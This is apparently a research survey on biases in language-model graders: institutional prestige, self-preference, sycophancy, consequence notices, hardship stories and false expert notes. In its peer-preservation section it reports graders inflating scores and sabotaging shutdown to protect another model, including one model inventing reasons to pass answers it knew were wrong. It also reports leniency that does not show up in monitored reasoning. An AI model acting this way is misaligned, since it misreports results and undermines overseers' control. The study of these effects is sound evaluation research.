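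Macharla Vasu and colleagues then looked beneath the written scores. A language model computes a probability $P(r)$ for each possible score $r$ before it writes one, and these give an average that the researchers call the soft rating:

$$\text{soft rating} = \sum_{r=1}^{10} r\,P(r)$$

Suppose a grader assigns 55% probability to a 6 and 45% to a 7. It writes 6, and its soft rating is 6.45. If a better affiliation moves three percentage points from the 6 to the 7, the grader still writes 6, but the soft rating rises to 6.48.

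Soft ratings rarely tie, so they show many more differences than written scores do. For Ministral 8B, a small model, strong institutions had the higher written score in 4.3% of comparisons and the higher soft rating in 68.6%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that training masks a bias in the models without removing it. But rounding to whole numbers is enough to explain the gap, because the preference is no more one-sided in soft ratings once ties are left out. Strong institutions won 74% of Ministral's untied comparisons on written scores and 72% on soft ratings. In five of the seven models with soft ratings, strong institutions' share of the wins on accepted papers was also slightly lower on soft ratings than on written scores.

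Statements about the author's career affected scores more than the name of an institution did. Depending on the model, a paper scored higher in roughly 20% to 50% of comparisons when its author was said to have 100 papers at top venues rather than none, and it rarely scored lower. Several models also favored a senior researcher over an undergraduate in more than a quarter of comparisons on accepted papers. Some reviews explicitly cited the affiliation as evidence. One described a University of Lagos address as a sign of limited resources, and another called a Carnegie Mellon address a good sign.

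In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested only one model, GPT-4o mini, on ten papers already published in a leading journal, but collected 402,500 responses. They paired 40 invented names with Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities in the same states, which largely separates the effect of prestige from that of nationality. Listing a less prestigious university lowered the quality score by 1.0% when the model acted as editor and by 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. The share of reviews recommending rejection also rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, though that increase was only just statistically significant.

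In a separate exercise, Howell and colleagues asked another OpenAI model to invent CVs for the same authors. The model gave authors at Harvard and Stanford more publications, more citations and greater job security. The halo effect predicts associations of this kind, although the exercise can't show that they caused the lower scores.

### A bonus for having a name

Howell and colleagues also found that a named author scored higher than an anonymous one, by 1.3% with the editor and 1.0% with the reviewer. These figures appear to describe the reference author in their statistical model, a white man at a prestigious university. If so, a white man at a less prestigious university would still score 0.3% to 0.4% higher than an anonymous author, after subtracting the penalty for his university. The grader was therefore lenient towards both men, but more so towards the one at the prestigious university.

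Adding an affiliation makes some model graders more lenient and others harsher, whether the institution is strong or weak. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set an acceptance threshold for four of their models and counted the decisions that changed when an affiliation appeared. With QwQ-32B, a strong institution turned 21% of rejections into acceptances and 3% of acceptances into rejections. For a weak institution, the figures were 17% and 8%. With two DeepSeek models, either kind of institution turned 17% to 24% of acceptances into rejections and 3% to 7% of rejections into acceptances. Strong institutions did better than weak ones in all four models, but in QwQ-32B and the two DeepSeek models that difference was smaller than the effect of adding any affiliation.

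Besides an anonymous version, an experiment needs one with an ordinary name. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, added famous researchers' names to 1,000 abstracts and compared the scores with those for the same abstracts without a name. Scores often rose, but an unknown name might have raised them too. (Popov cites another 2026 study, by Rospocher, in which authors' publication records and institutions affected graders' decisions.)

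Sajeva and Merialdo also attached invented CVs to 500 abstracts. Weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than strong CVs or famous names raised them. However, many abstracts already had top marks, so their scores had more room to fall than to rise. To get around this, they looked for increases in the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts and decreases in the highest-scoring tenth. But extreme scores tend to move back toward the average after almost any change to the prompt, so the CVs may not have caused those shifts.

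An experiment on grading computer programs provides better evidence that a bad label matters more than a good one. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) added a comment saying that an expert or a beginner had written the program, then asked models whether it was correct. The table shows GPT-4o's average results for C++, Python, Java and JavaScript.

| Comment in the program | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
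|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 40% |
| Expert | 88% | 42% |
| Beginner | 81% | 34% |

The acceptance rate for incorrect programs had plenty of room to rise or fall, so a ceiling effect can't explain why "beginner" changed it more than "expert" did. The acceptance rates for correct and incorrect programs also rose and fell together. The comment therefore seems to have changed how strict GPT-4o was, but hardly changed its ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. Because it graded beginners more strictly, it accepted fewer incorrect programs but rejected more correct ones.

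### Nationality

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, collected 192,000 assessments from four models on 4,800 statements about social and political topics. The prompt either gave no source or attributed the statement to a person, a person from China, France or the United States, or one of several AI sources. The models rated how much they agreed with each statement, not how well it was written, so the results show bias in judgment but not exactly leniency in grading.

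When no source was given for the statements, average agreement was usually above 90%. Attributing them to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall fall, 6.2 points compared with no source. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

DeepSeek seems to have been judging whether the opinion suited the speaker. Its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support Beijing's position. General hostility to Chinese authors doesn't explain this very well, because the same label slightly *raised* its agreement on the war in Gaza. The question of whether an opinion suits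 its author wouldn't arise for most essays or programs, which may be why Popov found so little difference between Chen and Sergey.

An anonymous paper's wording can still hint at where its author comes from. *Style over Substance?* rewrote 504 anonymous research papers in wording typical of native or non-native English writers, without adding grammatical errors. Models from 2025 and 2026 changed their scores only slightly, and not all in the same way. They were much more consistent in giving higher scores to papers rewritten to sound more confident.

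### Alharbi's null result

Alharbi found that institutional affiliation made no difference when two models graded 165 research papers under prestigious and obscure affiliations. The same models gave the papers inflated scores.

| Average score out of 10 | Anonymous | High prestige | Low prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

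Score compression could have hidden a preference. When these models read only the text, their average scores for clear rejections and clear acceptances differed by no more than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The gap between high and low prestige was only 0.05 or 0.06 points, but that is at least a quarter of the gap that a very large difference in quality produced.

The low-prestige institutions were also invented, with modest-sounding names. A model can't have learned the reputation of an institution that doesn't exist, so the test may have missed a penalty for real low-status universities. But the invented names can't explain why the prestigious institutions, which were real, hardly raised scores above those for anonymous papers.

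Alharbi also removed the reference lists from every version, but this is unlikely to have caused the null result. Reference lists often reveal who wrote a paper, so leaving them in would have weakened both the anonymous version and the false affiliations. The graders also caught planted errors about equally often in all three versions, so prestige did not make them worse at finding errors.

Alharbi's null result conflicts with the other studies less than it seems to. If every win in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment was by a single point, GPT-4o mini, which scored the strong institution higher in 15.3% of comparisons and the weak one higher in 6.2%, favored strong institutions by an average of 0.09 points. The average across all nine models is about 0.07. Howell and colleagues' penalty of 0.6% to 1.0% is at most one point out of 100, or 0.1 out of 10. Alharbi's gaps of 0.05 and 0.06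 are close to both. They could be chance, since Alharbi gives no margin of error, but they are not evidence against a preference as small as the other two studies found.

### Why some effects are larger

The models' age doesn't explain the differences. Alharbi's models are about as old as those in the other institution experiments, and Popov's much newer ones still responded to a filename. Model size doesn't reliably predict the effect either. The smallest of Sajeva and Merialdo's four models was the least affected by author information, but one of the largest in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 70B, changed fewer scores in response to affiliations than almost any other. None of these studies tested university names on the newest models, so it is unclear whether models' preference for prestigious universities has shrunk.

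The strength of the cue matters. When the same models read the same papers, they reacted more to a list of 100 publications than to a famous university. A longer record is also better evidence about an author, so a grader that estimates quality from reputation should give it more weight.

The evidence is mixed for the prediction that names matter most when quality is hard to judge. The very large effect on literary style fits it. So do Howell and colleagues' editor scores, in which the penalty for a less prestigious university was 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in biology and 1.7% in the social sciences, though with only three or four papers in each field. But Sajeva and Merialdo found effects of similar size in most fields, including mathematics. Alharbi's graders could barely tell good papers from bad and, if the prediction were right, should therefore have relied heavily on affiliations,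 but they didn't.

### How do the effects compare with those in people?

Only some of these results can be compared with those from human graders. Accept or reject decisions can, because the effects can be expressed as changes in log-odds. In Howell and colleagues' experiment, the rise in rejections from 6.7% to 7.2% is a change of 0.08. At the web search conference that tested human reviewers, a top university affiliation raised a paper's log-odds by 0.46. Prestige therefore affected GPT-4o mini's decisions much less than those reviewers' decisions, although the papers it judged had already passed peer review at a leading journal and the two studies defined prestige differently.

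Calling a programmer a beginner lowered GPT-4o's log-odds of accepting a correct program by 0.40 and an incorrect one by 0.26. These drops are closer to the 0.7 penalty that reviewers gave the unknown author of the finance paper. Haverals and Martin's comparison is better than either of these because people and models judged the same passages under the same labels. The models' bias was about two and a half times as large as people's in log-odds, but it favoured human authors in general, not famous ones.

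## Do model graders favour their own work and those they have dealt with before?

Developers often have a model check its own work or choose between its own answer and another model's. The model could overrate its own writing (self-preference) or grade more leniently whatever the conversation presents as its own (self-attribution bias). Self-preference is harder to measure because the experimenter has to compare different texts, and the model's own text may be better. An experiment on self-attribution bias can use the same text twice and change only whether the conversation presents it as the model's own.

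### Recognition and familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) argue that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They trained models to become better or worse at recognising their own text. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could recognise it with over 90% accuracy. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text, and the relationship was roughly linear.

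A model could also favour its own text without recognising it, simply because the text is familiar. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th word before seeing it. The perplexity is 2 if every word has a probability of 50%, and 10 if every word has a probability of 10%. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because it tends to choose words to which it assigns high probability.

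A grader that relies on recognition should favour only its own text, while one that relies on familiarity should favour any text it finds predictable, whoever wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that fit familiarity better. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that models gave higher scores to text with lower perplexity, meaning text they found more predictable. Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) found that models also favour the output of related models. This second result is weaker evidence for familiarity, because a grader might mistake a related model's text for its own.

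### Are the model's own answers simply better?

Both explanations assume that the bias exists. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, checked this with mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions that have known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, without being told which model had written each answer. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in mathematics comparisons with exactly one correct answer, its choice was correct 97% of the time.

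The same model did much worse when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, choosing its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. Stronger models generally made fewer mistakes, but they were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

This looks like bias, but a model that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to judge the answers, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They kept the question and the better answer the same, but replaced the grader's own worse answer with a worse answer from another model. The bias is then

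$$\Delta s = s(\text{own worse answer}) - s(\text{another model's worse answer})$$

where $s$ is the average probability that the grader picks the worse answer. (Chen and colleagues counted verdicts instead of averaging probabilities, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.) The table shows some of the results.

| Grader and task | Picks its own worse answer | Picks another model's worse answer | Difference |
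|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65% | 42% | +23 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62% | 43% | +19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 48% | 50% | −2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21% | 25% | −4 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | 67% | −18 |

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. Some of the larger models still showed a substantial bias, especially on general knowledge, although those results come from only 50 to 60 questions each. Panickssery and colleagues had linked self-preference to self-recognition on news summaries. On that task, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to pick a worse summary when it was their own than when another model had written it.

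The control would be unfair if the other models' wrong answers were easier to spot, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the other model gave the same wrong answer as the grader. The results were similar. The news summaries have no correct answer, so the researchers used GPT-5 to decide which was better.

All these graders are fairly old. Chae and colleagues used newer ones, and removed writing style from the comparison by having each of ten models choose 20 story ideas from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models' choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. The models then graded all the selections, which were unlabelled.

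Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than others' on a seven-point scale, but nearly all the other graders also gave Kimi's selections high scores. Grok 4.3 scored its own selections 0.67 points lower than others'. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each grader, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points among the eight graders that used enough of the scale to distinguish good selections from bad.

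Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a model's own choices should be the most familiar to it. But every selection consisted of sentences from the same list, which removed most of the word-by-word predictability that perplexity measures. The result is therefore better evidence that models don't favour their own choices of story ideas than that they don't favour their own prose.

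*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a study of university marking, also found no sign that model graders favour AI-written prose. Human markers gave AI-written and student essays almost the same average, while model graders scored the AI-written ones lower.

### The same code in a different turn

The program that runs a chat model divides the conversation into turns and marks each one as the user's or the model's. A developer can put any text in either kind of turn. If a user pastes in code and asks for a rating, the model treats the code as supplied by the user, but it treats the same code in one of its own turns as something it has already said.

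Khullar and colleagues tested whether this affects grading. Ten models wrote patches, which are changes to a program meant to fix a reported fault, for real problems from a collection called SWE-bench. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common. They ran each problem's official tests to find out which patches worked. The models then rated the patches out of 10 in three formats:

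- In a new conversation, the user's message contained the patch and asked for a rating.
- In the previous-turn format, the patch appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

To measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad, Khullar and colleagues used the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If $r_{\text{pass}}$ is the rating of a randomly chosen patch that passes its tests, and $r_{\text{fail}}$ is the rating of one that fails, then

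$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{pass}} > r_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r_{\text{pass}} = r_{\text{fail}})$$

A perfect grader has an AUROC of 1, and one that rates at random has an AUROC of 0.5. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, its AUROC was 0.99. This fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. If a tie counts as half an error, GPT-5 misordered about 1 in 100 pairs of good and bad patches in a new conversation, and about 8 and 11 in 100 in the other two formats, respectively.

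The AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so GPT-5 had become somewhat worse at telling working patches from failing ones and hadn't just lowered its pass mark. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, though the upper limit of the rating scale could have caused some of the difference.

GPT-5 detected the faults in the same patches when it saw them in a new conversation, so this result can't be explained by the grader missing faults, as earlier experiments suggested many lenient graders do.

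Presenting a patch in the model's own turn doesn't explain the bias by itself either. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. The other models followed the same pattern, and most of the inflation occurred when a model rated a patch it had written. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models must recognise their own answers in some way. But recognition alone isn't enough, because GPT-5 rated its own patches accurately in a new conversation. The bias seems to occur only when a model wrote the patch and the patch appears in its own turn. A developer who tests a self-checking model only on other models' code could therefore miss it.

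Simply telling a grader that it had written a patch made little difference. Khullar and colleagues asked graders to rate the security risk of unsafe patches, not their correctness. They put each patch in the user's message and said that the grader had written it, said that another model had, or didn't mention an author. Each model's average ratings under these three conditions usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale.

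This seems to conflict with Chae and colleagues, who found that explicit labels did matter. Calling a set of story ideas "your own selection" instead of another language model's raised its score by 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7, regardless of who had chosen it. But that is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%, so the results may not differ much. When they repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by only 0.20 on a scale from 1 to 10. It raised the scores for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

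The evidence on essays is much weaker than the evidence on code. Khullar and colleagues had models rate how harmful an essay or action was, using ethical scenarios and dilemmas posted on Reddit. They presented identical items either neutrally or as the model's own. They report that ratings more often became milder than harsher when the item was presented as the model's own. But in their ranking of ten models by average change, only three became milder. Claude 3.5 Haiku's ratings became 0.74 points milder, while Gemma 3 27B's became 2.42 points harsher. The models hadn't written these texts and were judging harm rather than quality, so the results give little reason to expect a model to overmark its own essays.

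### Models that have worked together

A model's past dealings with another model can also affect its grading. In a 2026 study of what they call peer preservation, Potter and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz had a model grade another model's work, knowing that a score below a set threshold would lead to the other model's shutdown. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that graders inflated scores to keep the other model above the threshold, though the prompts never asked them to protect it.

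*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication of the study, describes the tasks. In one, the grader compared 20 of the other model's answers with a benchmark. The researchers had chosen answers that deserved to fail. In another, it graded a year of a company's financial results from A to C. The company had lost money all year, and its guidelines required a C, which would trigger the shutdown.

The researchers also varied the history between the two models. A record of the models' past collaboration gave a cooperative partner a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a mixed one 5.2 and an uncooperative one 2.1. Depending on the version of the experiment, the grader found this record in a company file, in both a file and its own instructions, or in a stored memory that it retrieved before starting.

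In the replication, which covered five models with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and history, graders favoured the other model regardless of their history with it, and more so when the two had worked together well. The replication confirmed the direction of the effect in most tasks, but not its size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. These comparisons include sabotage of the shutdown as well as inflated scores.

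*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) also reports differences between models. GPT-5.2 misreported results at a moderate rate whatever the history, while Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct and wrote in its reasoning that this would lift the score above the threshold, so it had evidently identified the answers as wrong.

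The threat of shutdown could make a grader generous by itself, but it was present whatever the grader's history with its partner, so it can't explain why trusted partners did better. A record of good cooperation might also suggest that the partner is competent, which a grader unsure about an answer could reasonably take into account. But in the benchmark task the grader could check the answers directly, so it had little reason to rely on reputation.

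Role-play is a more serious alternative explanation. The experiments were set at a fictional company called OpenBrain, where a model had to decide the fate of a partner it trusted. A model trained on a lot of fiction may continue this as a story about loyalty, even if it has no general tendency to favour its partners. Potter and colleagues list role-play among the possible causes, along with patterns copied from training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models. Their results don't show which is right. If the cause is role-play, past cooperation should have less effect when the same records appear in a routine grading task with no shutdown. The inflated scores would be just as wrong whatever the cause, but they would be less likely in ordinary marking if the model was role-playing.

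### Friendly users and stored memories

Researchers have studied how models treat the people they talk to mainly through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which models gave in more to an opinion stated in the first person than to the same opinion stated in the third. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses Syco-Bench, a set of tests that includes a measure of how much a model favours the user's idea over another person's. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) looks for praise that is out of proportion to the user's contribution, including praise that replaces necessary criticism. All three concern agreement or praise, and a model that praises an essay too warmly might still give it the right mark.

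Many chat services store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) finds that these profiles tend to increase agreement with the user. They had no such effect in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because the model was poor at building them.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a larger experiment with 14 models and 3,298 messages written for invented users. Each message contained a claim. The researchers counted inappropriate agreement, cases where a model accepted or failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. They compared each model's reply to the message alone with its reply when other text came before the message.

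| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +7.0 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.5 |
| Profile, then a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding | +2.4 |
| Long conversation with a user, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Long conversation about science, mathematics and coding, no profile | −1.5 |

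The profile alone raised the average rate of inappropriate agreement from roughly 22% to 29%. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different user had little effect, so the extra text can't have caused the increase.

The profile describes the user, which isn't quite rapport. The long conversations are closer to rapport, and their effect was only about 2 points. It also appeared when the conversation came from a different invented user, so it doesn't seem to depend on a relationship with one person. However, the researchers wrote the conversations in advance. Khullar and colleagues found that models reacted most strongly to turns the models had written themselves, so a real conversation might have a larger effect.

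One of the five topics in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' messages was the user's own work, and responding to those messages is close to grading. But the figures above combine all five topics, and the models weren't giving marks. We therefore can't use an increase of 7 points in inappropriate agreement to estimate how many points a friendly user's essay would gain.

The replication of the peer-preservation study combines grading with a history between the model and a person. In one version, the model retrieved a stored memory of how well it had worked with a human employee, then graded that employee, who would lose their job if the score was too low. Across four models, graders protected the employee about as much as another AI model, so the favouritism doesn't seem to be specific to other AI systems.

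This still differs from a student who chats with a model and then asks it to mark an essay, because the employee wasn't the one talking to the grader and a job was at stake. A direct test would have the model mark the same essay after a friendly conversation and after an equally long neutral one, each time presenting it once as the user's work and once as a stranger's. The neutral conversation is necessary because, in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding made models slightly less agreeable.

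## Do stakes, hardship stories and other people's opinions change a model's verdict?

A prompt often contains more than the work to be graded. It may include the consequences of a low score, the author's account of a difficult year, or an earlier reviewer's opinion. A lenient grader gives milder verdicts when it reads this extra text, while a deferential grader moves towards whatever opinion it reads, even one harsher than its own. The two are easy to confuse when the added text favours the author, so the most useful experiments also include text that goes against the author.

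### A warning about consequences

In the main test of stakes, by Gupta and colleagues, three graders (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and DeepSeek-V3) labelled answers safe or unsafe. Each answer was good, borderline, a refusal or overtly harmful. Most responded to prompts from two collections of safety tests, HarmBench and WildGuard, and the rest to ordinary questions from MT-Bench. Under one notice in the graders' instructions, the graded model would be retrained if it scored low. Under another, it would be permanently shut down if it scored low, and under a third, it would be released if it scored high.

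The largest shift on the safety tests was DeepSeek-R1's 9.8-point fall on borderline HarmBench answers under the release notice. Gupta and colleagues claim more broadly that the graders consistently became more lenient. They count 58 of 72 results as lenient, across three graders, three notices, four kinds of answer and two safety collections. If each result were a coin toss, the chance of at least 58 lenient results would be below 0.1%.

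Their full tables show a weaker pattern. Only 46 of the 72 shifts are towards leniency, while 16 are towards severity and 10 are exactly zero. The zeros shouldn't count as lenient, and including them would still give only 56. Six of the zeros come from Qwen's verdicts on refusals. Qwen had called none of those refusals unsafe, so it couldn't have become more lenient.

The 72 results aren't independent either. Each grader judged each group of answers once without a notice, and Gupta and colleagues compared all three notices with that single result. If it was too high by chance, all three shifts would look lenient. Averaging over the notices leaves 24 groups, of which 17 shifted towards leniency, 5 towards severity and 2 not at all. If the 22 that shifted were equally likely to go either way, the chance of 17 or more shifting towards leniency would be about 0.8%, so the leniency probably isn't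 due to chance. This calculation still overstates the evidence, because the three graders judged the same answers. Most of the leniency also comes from one collection.

| | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient shifts | 30 | 16 |
| No shift | 3 | 7 |
| Shifts towards severity | 3 | 13 |
| Average shift, all answers | −2.7 points | −0.5 points |
| Average shift, borderline answers | −5.9 points | −1.3 points |

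The published averages don't show this difference. Qwen's average shift under the retraining notice is published as −2.5 points over both collections, but the full tables give −1.3. The −2.5 is the average for HarmBench alone, and Qwen's published averages for the other two notices also cover only HarmBench. Over all graders and notices, the average shift is −1.6 points, not the −2.9 implied by the published averages. All nine averages stay negative after the correction, though some are very small.

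MT-Bench, which the count of 72 leaves out, provides some further support. When Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 read a notice, the share of its borderline answers they called unsafe fell by 4 to 12.5 percentage points, but the share of its refusals they called unsafe rose by up to 11 points. DeepSeek-R1's results cover at most 13 of the 80 answers of each kind, so they add almost no evidence.

The remaining effect is a fairly consistent leniency towards borderline answers on HarmBench and MT-Bench. WildGuard shows very little leniency, except from DeepSeek-V3. Gupta and colleagues did not include a neutral notice for comparison, so some of the effect could come from adding any text at all.

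A wish to spare the graded model probably doesn't explain the leniency either. People who rate freelancers inflate their ratings partly to avoid hurting the freelancers, and a grader with the same motive should be most lenient when a low score means permanent shutdown. But the corrected average shift was −1.3 points for shutdown and −2.2 for retraining, which the notice described as a way to improve the model. However, the shutdown notice also called the evaluation a critical safety audit, which may have made the graders more careful and offset some of the leniency. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the leniency comes from a trained habit of avoiding conflict whenever an evaluation seems important. This would explain why the release notice had a similar effect to the threats, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

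### Reasoning that never mentions the notice

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for signs of the notice, using words such as "retrain", "shut down", "production" and "consequence". They report no matches in 4,560 verdicts and conclude that monitoring a grader's reasoning would not reveal the bias.

Finding no matches at all is strange, because several of these words could easily appear for other reasons. A grader assessing instructions for making a drug might well mention production, or the consequences of following them. The full tables also account for only 3,460 of the 4,560 verdicts. The search may have run on missing or incomplete reasoning, and someone would need to read a sample to find out. Even if the search worked, it shows only that the grader didn't use the listed words, not whether the notice influenced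 a particular verdict.

### Hardship stories and written rules

A story about the author's troubles is a more direct appeal to sympathy. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found almost no response to such stories in eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The models had to apply written rules to grade appeals, loan applications and emergency patients. In one case, a homeowner with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage, and the rules require at least 680. The models saw three versions of each case:

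- The first added an emotional story, here about insecure housing and personal danger.
- The second added a passage of about the same length on something unrelated, such as a botanical garden.
- The third changed a relevant fact, here by raising the credit score to 700.

The unrelated passage serves as a control that Gupta and colleagues' experiment lacked. The changed fact tests whether the models reverse a decision when they should. They did so 82% of the time overall and almost always in loan and medical cases, but only about half the time in two of the three grade appeals. In those two appeals, a model whose verdict the story didn't change may have been unresponsive to relevant facts too.

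Across 14,618 decisions, the rate of favourable outcomes was 0.1 percentage points lower with the emotional story than with the unrelated passage (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). More intense stories had no more effect than mild ones. In matched pairs, 2.9% of decisions differed between the two versions, and slightly more than half of those changes went against the applicant, a pattern that ordinary randomness would produce.

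Chun and Elkins express the size of the effect as Cohen's $h$:

$$h = \left|\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}\,\right|$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the approval rates with and without the story. As with log-odds, a change of a given number of percentage points produces a larger $h$ near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Their value of 0.003 is equivalent to a rise from 50% to 50.15%. They compare it with values of 0.3 to 0.8 from research on people, which are equivalent to rises from 50% to 65% and from 50% to 86%.

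The comparison with people is loose, because no people judged these cases. The closest human evidence comes from 48 studies in which a judge told jurors to disregard some of the evidence. Such evidence often bears on guilt, so jurors have a reason to use it. But a hardship story has no bearing on whether 672 is more than 680, so a loan officer might ignore it too.

The controls within the experiment are better. The original prompts labelled the story inadmissible and told the models to ignore it, so Chun and Elkins removed these protections in stages. With no instruction about the story, the approval rate rose by 1.0 point. When they also removed the rules against considering personal stories and placed the story among the facts of the case, it rose by 2.4 points. They call this negligible because they had set 3 points as the smallest effect that would matter, but the confidence interval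 runs from −1.1 to +5.8, so it doesn't exclude an effect almost twice that size. In a separate test, a blunt instruction to approve regardless of the rules raised approvals by 51 points, which shows that added text could influence the models, even though the story had little measured effect.

### Why a fixed threshold may protect a grader

A numerical threshold leaves very little to interpret, and it puts most cases far from the point where a small change in severity would matter. Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing a loan are 5, so it refuses 99.3% of the time. If a sad story lowers the log-odds by 0.4, the model still refuses 99.0% of the time, and most experiments would miss the change. In a borderline case, where the log-odds are 0, the same story lowers refusals from 50% to 40%.

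Chun and Elkins therefore have strong evidence that hardship stories don't change clear decisions, but much weaker evidence that they don't change less clear ones. In the three ambiguous cases they tested, approvals rose by 2.3 points on average, and by 8.2 in a grade appeal that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress". Neither increase was statistically significant, but the interval for the grade appeal runs from −1.5 to +17.9, so a large effect remains possible. In a further test on immigration rules, which allow more exceptions, approvals rose by only 0.8 points on average, but this increase was statistically significant. The rise reached 6.1 points for Llama 3 8B, a small model.

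Sympathy doesn't sway every open-ended judgment. In *Judge AI* (2026), GPT decided an appeal in a war crimes case. Whether the defendant was sympathetic made no significant difference to its decision, even after the prompt told GPT that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. Mentioning sympathy in the prompt seems to have made GPT uphold the conviction more often.

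Marking essays and mathematics offers a rough comparison between open and fixed standards. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that writing style strongly affected two models' marks for essays but hardly affected their marks for mathematics. However, the models gave most of the mathematics answers nearly full marks, which may have hidden an effect. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that persuasive language could raise models' scores for incorrect mathematics, so wording can affect marks even when there is a right answer.

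### A false note from an expert

Other people's opinions change a model's verdict much more than stakes or hardship stories do. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) asked graders to judge whether AI agents had completed tasks such as reorganising files, updating a database or fixing a program. The graders could check the work themselves by reading the whole record of an attempt, running code and inspecting the results. The researchers also had an independent check of which agents had succeeded.

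Each grader first judged every attempt three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with one added sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the attempt and was confident of the opposite verdict. The added sentence affected Claude Opus 4.7 most, overturning an average of 40% of its correct verdicts across five collections of tasks. Results for one grader on one collection ranged from 3%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on programming tasks, to 77% (36 of 47 verdicts), for Qwen3-235B on database tasks.

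Without a note, Opus was the most accurate of the four graders, at 76.3%. With a false note against every verdict it had got right, its accuracy fell to 47.0%, the lowest of the four. Sonnet's fell only from 74.7% to 66.8%. In two of the five collections, Sonnet was grading its own attempts and changed its verdicts less often than Opus, which Brown and colleagues think could be self-preference. But Sonnet also resisted the false notes better than Opus in the other three, so self-preference can't explain the whole difference.

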